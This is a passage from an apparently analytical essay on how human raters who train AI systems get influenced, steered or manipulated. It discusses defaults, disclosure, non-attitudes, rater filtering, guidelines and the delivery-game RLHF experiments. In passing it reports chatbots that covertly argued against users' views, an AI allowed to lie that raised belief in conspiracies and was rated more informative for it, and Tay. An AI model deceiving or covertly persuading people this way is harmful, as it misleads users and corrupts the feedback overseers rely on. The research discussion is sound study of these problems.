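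Loewenstein and colleagues think their experiment understates how strongly disclosed defaults influence people. Participants knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to read theirs as a recommendation. A hospital that told patients it had chosen a default deliberately would also be recommending that option.

### Whether people endorse the answers they keep

People who learn about a default and get a second chance to choose may give the same answer for reasons other than approval, so disclosure may leave much of the objection to nudging unanswered. Loewenstein and colleagues offer several explanations for why people kept their answers, but could not tell which was right. The default may have led people to think about the treatments in a way that made the ticked answer seem sensible. They may not have bothered to think again, or they may have wanted to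 be consistent with what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Only the first of these looks like endorsement. Saving clicks cannot explain why the effect persisted, because the second form was blank and everyone had to fill it in again, but people may still have repeated their answers to avoid thinking. The researchers acknowledge that the desire for consistency should matter less in a real decision about one's own death than in an online exercise.

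Because people were assigned to the forms at random, the two groups should have had the same wishes on average before they saw one, so the 11-point gap on the blank form must come from the first form, apart from chance. If a default never pushes anyone away from the ticked answer, about 36 in 100 answers would have been for comfort and 22 in 100 for prolonging life whichever form came first. Another 11 in 100 would have been for comfort only if the first form had favoured it. The people who gave those 11 answers had been told about the default and were free to change their minds.

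A person who had never thought about feeding tubes may form a sincere view while looking at a box that is already ticked. But a different form would have led some of these people to a different, equally sincere view. A person can therefore endorse an answer that isn't evidence of what they wanted before being asked. For an advance directive, a sincere view formed on the day may be good enough. It is a bigger problem for a developer who treats the answer as a measurement and trains a system on it.

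A stricter version of Bovens's check would reverse the default a few weeks later and test whether the preference survives. There is some reason to doubt that it would. In a conference poster, *Defaults increase the probability that patients prefer comfort care*, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) found that a comfort default raised the odds of someone overriding the patient's recorded preferences by about 30%, compared with a form without defaults. Reduced confidence accounted for the effect.

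People sometimes push back against a default they have been told about. In another poster study, with 343 participants, Chew (2023) found that learning of a default that went against their own preference made people feel reactance, the irritation that comes when something threatens one's freedom to choose. Those who felt more reactance were more interested in learning how to record their own wishes. A default that clashes with what someone wants is easy to notice and gives them a reason to act. People with no clear preference don't have that reason, so their silence is poor evidence of consent.

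### Knowing that an answer will train an AI

Disclosure can also lead raters to answer with the purpose of their judgments in mind, which is different from resisting a nudge. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find insulting.

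In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this during the game. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

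People training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than people who were not training one. They might have done so to face a more generous AI later, so a second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group who were told that only other people would ever face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were not training one. The difference from people not training an AI was roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second, estimated from the reported test statistics.

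Treiman and colleagues describe this as sacrificing money for fairness, but the sacrifice was small. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and usually nothing. The study shows that knowing about the training changed people's choices, but it is weak evidence of how much money they would give up to train an AI to be fair.

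*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, which makes it less likely that people were just behaving well for a camera. Participants also played again two or three days later, after being told that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected unfair offers at a higher rate.

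The researchers call this a habit, which seems a strong word for the result of a single session of about five minutes. Some participants may have just repeated what they remembered doing. Still, withdrawing the disclosure did not restore the earlier behaviour, so a developer who tells raters what their answers are for, and later wants to know how they would have answered without knowing, may have to ask different people.

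It is also unclear what the participants were trying to do. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool says they may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this explanation. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them in future. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign that they relied more on intuition than calculation.

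People's answers are not necessarily truer when they don't know they are training an AI. Which answers are more useful depends on what the developer needs to know. Treiman gives the example of drivers in St. Louis, who often run short yellow lights. If they knew they were training a self-driving car, they might drive more carefully, and the car would learn a style that could be dangerous in St. Louis traffic. A chatbot developer, though, may well want to know how people think the chatbot should behave, and knowing about the training helps raters answer that question.

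The participants also had to guess how the AI would learn from them, because nobody told them. A rater who knows that an answer will train a system, but not how, may exaggerate or punish to teach it a lesson, and the algorithm may then learn the wrong thing. Some people will have worse motives. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to post racist messages. The company shut it down within 16 hours.

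### Open argument and hidden argument

Hidden influence isn't always stronger than open influence, though people usually fear it more. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an openly persuasive one.

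Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Some of that larger effect would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the 21 points shrank in the same proportion, 8 or 9 would be left, still far more than the 1 point from covert argument.

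But the groups differed in more than openness. The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails may hardly ever mention it. The open chatbot discussed it with people for a whole conversation. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind on a political topic. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48%. In the second of the two experiments, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no significant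 difference. So although open influence can be much stronger than hidden influence, as Velez and colleagues found, people are still harder to persuade once they know that someone is trying.

Half or somewhat more of the influence remained in both this study and the one on care directives. The results look opposed because Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise how much of the default effect survived disclosure, while Orchinik and Rand emphasise how much persuasion the warning removed.

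Any influence that remains is easier to defend if it comes from good reasons, and some evidence suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations with AI that reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was not detectably different when the AI was told to give relevant facts and counterarguments but not told to persuade. It was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) likewise trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

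Information can be false, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that was allowed to lie. The AI could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants it had argued into believing a theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than did those it had argued out of one. Training a system on such ratings would reward it for misleading people openly, with what looked to them like reasons.

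Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. A rater comparing two confident answers mostly needs to know which claims to drop, so a specific correction is more useful than a general warning to be on guard. The correction also has to come before the developer trains on the rating.

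## Raters without settled views, and guidelines that settle them

Correcting a false claim helps a rater who formed a view because of it. But some raters may have no view until somebody asks for one, so it is hard to say what a leading question or a slanted screen has distorted. A developer accused of steering these raters could reply that they had no preference to distort.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

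*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) examined political surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers changed so much that many people seemed to be choosing at random. Philip Converse, a political scientist, later called such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion may still offer one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

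Converse tested a deliberately extreme model of these answers, in which nobody really changed their mind and anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing. On a yes-or-no question, half of the guessers would give the same answer twice by chance, so if 20 in 100 people switch, about 40 were guessing under this model. A rater who gives the same answer twice may therefore still have no opinion.

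Later analysts argued that measurement error better explains the unstable survey answers, which would mean the questions are partly to blame. The political scientist John Zaller, who had explained many survey answers as products of what political elites say, came to think he had understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to put into words in a survey. Unstable answers can therefore come from people who care about something.

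Psychologists have described a less drastic possibility, that people have wants but work out a particular preference only when someone asks. The classic evidence comes from bets. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Someone with a fixed ranking would put the bets in the same order both times. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Paul Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the method of asking can reverse them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who later edited a book with the same title, describe people building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

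A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks output A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. The usual preference model would convert that 75% into a reward difference of about 1.1. But a developer who always asks the same way sees only one context, so they cannot tell a weak preference from a strong one.

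### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in two collections of ratings. They sorted responses into four types. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot. A measurement artifact comes from a confusing task or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if the rater is still making up their mind.

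The first collection, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbots' replies. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt on different occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers read each case and assigned it to a type.

| Type of response | One rater's scores for the same reply | Cases | Suggested treatment |
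|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the way of asking, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
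| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training, allowing for differences between people |

The researchers selected only cases with large gaps, so these numbers do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about each reply. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. That seems right for "Hello", but it makes the link between trivial content and non-attitudes partly a matter of definition.

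How often raters contradict themselves is less certain. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar PRISM items (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs involved identical replies, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently. A check on about 44,000 pairs gave a rate of 55%.

The second collection comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children. Raters were asked to use their own values and judgment.

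Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this collection and judged three of them equivalent in meaning. When one person had rated both requests in an equivalent pair, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. In the other four pairs, one request was clearly worse, but in 8% of comparisons the rater scored the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points.

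Some of the three equivalent pairs are more convincing than others. In one pair, the first request is about how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second is for "detailed steps". Elsewhere the researchers treat a stated safe purpose as a good reason for a lower harm rating, so a careful rater could score these two differently. The reactor pair is a cleaner test, and 24% of raters gave its two requests scores more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Wording seems to matter most on technical subjects that most raters know little about.

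### Dropping the inconsistent raters

If some raters are unreliable, a developer might remove them. To see what would happen, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that rater's scores

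A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random handful of their scores. The researchers split the raters at the median and compared the two halves. They also drew groups of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request scored above 50 for harm.

Li and colleagues report in their summary that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. Their detailed results support smaller effects. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6 to 7 points. Using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be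 the sum of these two results. The verdicts were also unusually easy to flip because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests.

The ratio can make a discerning rater look inconsistent. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a demand for instructions. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second rater may simply be telling the requests apart, but will get the higher ratio unless their scores on other subjects are just as spread out. This may also help explain why the "consistent" raters looked stricter, since scores can't vary much within a theme if nearly all of them are close to 100.

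The 17 flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models. A developer also couldn't easily screen people in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

Li and colleagues had collected the ratings to study disagreement, which they regard as evidence of differing values. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. So some of the disagreement comes from who the raters are, and some is probably noise.

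A more direct check is to show raters some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would cost another $250. The repeats would catch raters who answer at random but miss someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

### When a changed answer is a better one

Repeating a question also doesn't tell a developer why the answer changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of child dependants and past violent crimes. The analysis included 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six scenarios appeared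 twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the scenario involved more trade-offs. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this, because answers were less stable when a person's other choices suggested the decision was close, and somewhat less stable when people took longer to decide.

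As the sessions went on, some participants relied more heavily on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Because the choices look the same either way, Keswani and colleagues argue that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

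Another 153 participants kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. A developer could improve the accuracy figures by leaving such people out, but some of them might still have been thinking hard about a difficult question.

A developer cannot decide whether an influence on a rater was fair just by checking whether the rater's answer stayed the same. A rater might change an answer after learning something relevant, which probably improves it, or because the question used a more alarming word, which does not. An answer can also stay the same out of careless habit.

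### Asking for a view or supplying a rule

Developers usually deal with raters who lack settled views by writing guidelines. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest replacing vague words such as "quality" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete", giving examples, and telling raters which criterion to put first. But a rater who follows such instructions may be reporting the developer's priorities.

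In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, which suits a developer who wants to find out what people think. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply a rule that the developer has chosen, such as a social media company's policy on hate speech.

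To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement within each group and kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
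| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A more official question with a short definition made no useful difference, and those raters seem to have relied on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but they did not reveal an existing consensus. The 93.7% agreement shows that people can follow a detailed rule, but it isn't evidence that they share the belief behind it. A rule that counted every post with an exclamation mark as hateful would also produce nearly perfect agreement.

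Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they want developers to choose one and tell others which they chose. Descriptive data is expensive to collect properly because representing a population takes dozens or hundreds of people per item. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that gathered views from 641 people but on only 15 examples. Reducing those views to a single majority label discards much of the information the developer paid to collect.

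Much of the data used in RLHF falls between the two approaches. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes a statement that Anthropic largely let the workers who rated its early systems use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. That is a descriptive instruction, but developers usually train a single reward model on such ratings, as if the raters shared one standard. OpenAI's screening and instructions, described earlier, come closer to the prescriptive approach.

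### The judgment that guidelines leave open

Rules also need interpreting. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who have discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. To measure raters' discretion, they took 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. They applied this to two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University.

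The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed on the better response or none of them favoured either one. Even when the principles agreed, human raters chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14 to 20% of the time in the Peking data.

Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters were not working from these 21 principles. The researchers chose the list themselves because neither dataset came with a complete one. They also relied on GPT-4o's interpretation of each principle. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o went against its own consensus less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus 9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 16%. Some of the human "arbitrariness" is therefore probably disagreement with GPT-4o.

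The finding that principles conflict is harder to dismiss. Writing more principles would not solve the problem, because new ones settle some cases but create conflicts in others. Making them narrower reduces the conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Someone still has to decide those cases, and a rater who clicks A or B doesn't explain the choice as a judge does in a written opinion.

The decision may not be the rater's. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that it can come from an instruction, a tie-breaking rule or the method of combining answers, and that nobody can recover it from the final labels. He argues for records that outsiders can review. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a practical version in which raters note which guideline they applied to each item. Such a record would at least let someone separate the company's rule from the rater's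 own judgment.

### The rater and the public

Giving a paid rater a guideline they disagree with is not manipulation, any more than giving a proofreader a house style they dislike. The rater knows about the influence and its purpose. They might lose their job for refusing to follow the guideline, but they agreed to apply the company's standard and were never asked for their own opinion. The guideline also gives them considerations relevant to the question, which is whether a response meets that standard.

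A developer fails the transparency test if it asks raters for their own views but quietly stops giving work to those who disagree with the company. Raters who don't notice will answer honestly without knowing that the developer is selecting them for their opinions. Raters who notice may start answering based on what they guess the company wants rather than on the quality of the response.

A company can wrong the public even when it treats every rater fairly. Suppose it writes a rule against discussing a political subject, trains raters to apply it, and then announces that its chatbot reflects "human preferences". Users may think they are seeing what most people want when they are seeing company policy. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", a process that creates a false impression of ethical compliance. The company's fault here is how it describes the data, which matters because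 people who object to a policy can demand that the company change it only if they know the policy is the company's.

Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in prescriptive guidelines because people can examine and dispute a written rule. But they can do so only if they can read it. Outsiders saw the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

Filtering raters can mislead the public in the same way. Dropping the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters wouldn't pressure anyone, but the remaining ratings would be stricter. The filter is a debatable choice that others can check if the developer reports it, but still presenting the result as the judgment of 100 people misrepresents what those people think.

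### Whether manipulation needs an earlier preference

The developer's reply has some merit in the case of true non-attitudes. If a rater has no view about a chatbot's greeting, a layout that moves the score from 50 to 60 doesn't override anything the rater cares about. The harm comes if the developer then trains a system on that score as though it expressed a human value.

The reply fails for constructed preferences. A juror should arrive at a trial with no opinion about the defendant. A lawyer who hides evidence to win the verdict doesn't distort any earlier opinion, but still manipulates the juror. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation discussed above don't require an earlier preference either. Noggle's standards for beliefs and attention, and Klenk's question about indifference to reasons, also apply to someone forming a view for the first time.

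So raters can still be manipulated when they construct their preferences. Responsibility for the manipulation then falls on whoever supplies the materials they use, usually the designer, though it can also be a trainer who teaches raters how to answer or an AI system whose outputs change what people want. That party arguably has a heavier responsibility towards raters without settled views because, as the experiment on care directives suggested, they are less able to resist influence.

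When raters have no settled view, identifying manipulation depends mostly on the reasons test. Asking a rater to consider accuracy and completeness separately helps them build a judgment from relevant considerations, whereas choosing the more alarming of two equivalent wordings does not. The reversibility test needs some adjustment because the rater has no earlier view to return to. But if the two wordings produce different answers, the honest course is to record that the answer depends on the wording rather than keep whichever answer suits the company.

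Developers also have an interest in believing that raters have no real preferences, because that would give them more freedom. They should have to test that belief on the items in question. Even for the reactor requests, which produced the most extreme contradiction, 58% of raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other. Where raters have no view, publishing a prescriptive guideline is more honest than asking for their opinion in cleverly chosen words, because the company then takes responsibility for a judgment it would be making either way.

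## Teaching raters to answer as the algorithm assumes: the delivery game experiments

Guidelines mostly tell raters what to value. A developer can also leave raters' values alone and teach them a different way of turning those values into answers. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Bradley Knox, Serena Booth and Peter Stone tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). Every RLHF algorithm assumes some preference model, and if people choose in another way, the algorithm infers the wrong preferences. Researchers often respond by looking for a more realistic model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people chose to better fit the model.

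### Two ways to judge a path

In their game, a delivery van moves around a grid of streets with roadblocks. Each move subtracts 1 point, or more on brick roads, and each coin adds 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. A rater sees two short paths, usually of three moves each, and picks one.

The most common preference model says that people compare the points earned along each path. This total is the partial return:

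partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. They call this shortfall regret. When every move has a predictable result, the formula is:

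regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V(start) is the highest total the van could still earn from the square where the path begins, and V(end) is the same figure for the square where it ends. A path of only the best moves has a regret of 0. Both models then use the logistic formula described earlier, one with the difference in partial return and the other with the difference in regret, where lower regret is better.

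Suppose the van is four moves from its destination. Its best possible score is 50 points minus one for each move, so V(start) is 46. Two paths each take two moves. The first picks up two coins but leaves the van six moves from the destination, while the second goes straight towards the destination.

| Path | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, ending 6 moves away | 0 | 44 | 46 − (0 + 44) = 2 |
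| Straight ahead, ending 2 moves away | −2 | 48 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |

The coin path is 2 points ahead on partial return, so that model gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. The direct path is 2 points better on regret, so the regret model gives the direct path the same 88%. (The example assumes that the van can collect each coin only once. In the actual game coins stay where they are, so the van could pass over one again on its way back, and the regret of the coin path would be 1.)

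Now suppose that raters judge by regret, and 88 out of 100 turn down the coins and choose the direct path. If an algorithm assumes that they judge by partial return, and it already has the right penalty for a move, it fits their choices best by assigning each coin a value of −1. It would then train a van to avoid coins, even though every rater understood that coins were good.

When nobody tries to influence them, people seem to lean towards judging by regret rather than partial return. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people and measured how well each model predicted them. The regret model typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for a coin toss (converted from the prediction losses they report). The difference is modest, and Knox and colleagues already suspected that training or the rating screen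 could push people towards judging by decisions or by outcomes.

The distinction matters less for most language models because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as raters start judging longer pieces of work. In a tutoring session, for example, a chatbot that gives away the answer does well if judged by what the student has received so far, but asking a good question may have put the student in a better position to learn.

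### Showing, training and rewording

All participants first learned the game by playing it on practice maps. The researchers expressed the rewards in dollars and explained that the aim was to maximise the van's profit. They then tried three ways of influencing how people compared paths.

The simplest method was to show people the relevant number. While choosing, 39 people saw each path's partial return, labelled "score", and 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the figures used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw neither. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and the researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. This could only be a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function and have no need to ask people for their preferences.

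The second method was training, with ten people in each group. One group learned to work out the "score so far", which is the partial return. They practised on three paths, then compared six pairs without guidance. After a worked example, they compared six more pairs and learned whether each answer was correct. The researchers then told them how not to choose, for instance not to pick a path just because the van might score more later, and gave them six final pairs with feedback. Another group went through the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths in the same order as regret when the paths start from the same square.

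The trained groups also got different questions in the main task. The partial-return group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?", the regret group was asked which had the highest "biggest possible final score", and the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the new question.

The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They chose these last two questions by suggesting candidates and voting on which were most likely to steer people as intended.

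Two follow-up experiments had ten people in each group. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship's paths in a new game with different rewards. The other reworded the question in a version of the delivery game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit.

When a tunnel's exit is random, a good decision can lead to a bad result. Suppose entering a tunnel is the best option and loses no points, and the van is equally likely to come out where it can expect 48 more points or where it can expect 36. Before entering, it can expect 42. If it comes out at the worse exit, the regret is still 0 because entering was the right decision, but the van's expected points have fallen by 6. A third preference model, change in expected return, includes that fall. The researchers tried to encourage raters to follow this model by asking, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

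The table shows how often people chose the path that the target model ranked higher, and whether the rewards learned from their answers were better than those learned from the control group's.

| Method | Target model | People (influenced / control) | Matching choices (control → influenced) | Significant shift? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
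| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
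| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

To judge the learned rewards, the researchers split each group's answers into batches, fitted a reward function to each batch and found the best way to play according to that function. They then counted how often playing that way came close to the best possible result in the real game. The verdicts in the last column come from comparing curves by eye, not from a statistical test.

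### Failures and side effects

Showing people a number clearly changed their choices, and so did training them. The evidence on rewording is weaker. It moved people towards partial return by about 10 percentage points, but the significance test treats some 430 answers as independent, even though they came from only nine people in each group. One or two people with unusual habits could account for much of the difference.

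Asking about "better decision-making" did little in the ordinary game, perhaps because uninfluenced people already chose by regret about 70% of the time. In the game with tunnels, the share of choices that matched regret fell, though not significantly. A group of experts chose the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move people towards change in expected return. It did not do so significantly, but it did make their answers fit the regret model significantly better. One plausible explanation is that "to start with" sounds like a choice made before setting off, when nobody knows where the tunnel will lead, so people would judge the decision and ignore the luck.

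Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and thought they were worse at working out the quantity they had learned. The researchers suspect fatigue. Yet the rewards learned from the regret group's answers were better than those learned from the control group's, even though the regret group's choices matched regret no more often than the control group's did. This is a reason to be cautious about the last column of the table.

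Training people in partial return moved their answers more than 20 points in the intended direction, but an algorithm that assumed partial return learned worse rewards from them than from the control group's answers. Knox and colleagues had already identified a likely cause. If every move on two three-move paths earned 1 point instead of losing 1, both totals would rise by 6 and the difference between them would stay the same. The answers therefore can't show which version is right, even though the van should deliver its package quickly if moves lose points and drive around forever if they earn them.

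Comparisons between paths of different lengths help the partial-return algorithm learn. The researchers added 50 artificial answers to each group's data, all about pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and the algorithm then did better with every group. Oddly, even without them, the algorithm had learned good rewards from the people trained in regret. Making raters conform to an algorithm's assumption does not guarantee that the algorithm will learn more from them.

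The same problem complicates the first experiment. Pairs in which one path ended early made up about 46% of the comparisons in the group shown partial return and 41% in the group shown regret, but only 21% in the control group. An algorithm that assumes partial return needs such pairs, so some of its improvement may have come from the choice of pairs rather than the numbers on the screen. The later experiments avoided this by giving every group the same pairs.

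The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. That removed 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of the 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Training in regret may simply have taught people the game more thoroughly.

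Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that if one group had merely understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both models best. Instead, each trained group's answers best fitted the model it had learned. But the regret group's answers also fitted partial return better than the control group's did. Better understanding probably partly explains that group's answers, and improving someone's understanding is the least objectionable way to influence them.

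### Whether only the expression changed

The researchers say they do not seek to alter a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to form a preference. If so, their methods would avoid a serious objection to influencing raters, because changing how people report their wants is much less troubling than changing the wants themselves. It may even help a developer understand what people want.

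Within the game, the claim is true largely by design. The researchers chose the rewards, taught them to everyone, and tested whether people had learned them. If someone preferred hitting sheep, the researchers took this as a sign of confusion or inattention and removed that person's answers. So the fixed reward function was an assigned goal, like the one a contractor accepts when judging answers by a company's standards. Some participants may have enjoyed collecting coins, but the experiment didn't use such personal preferences.

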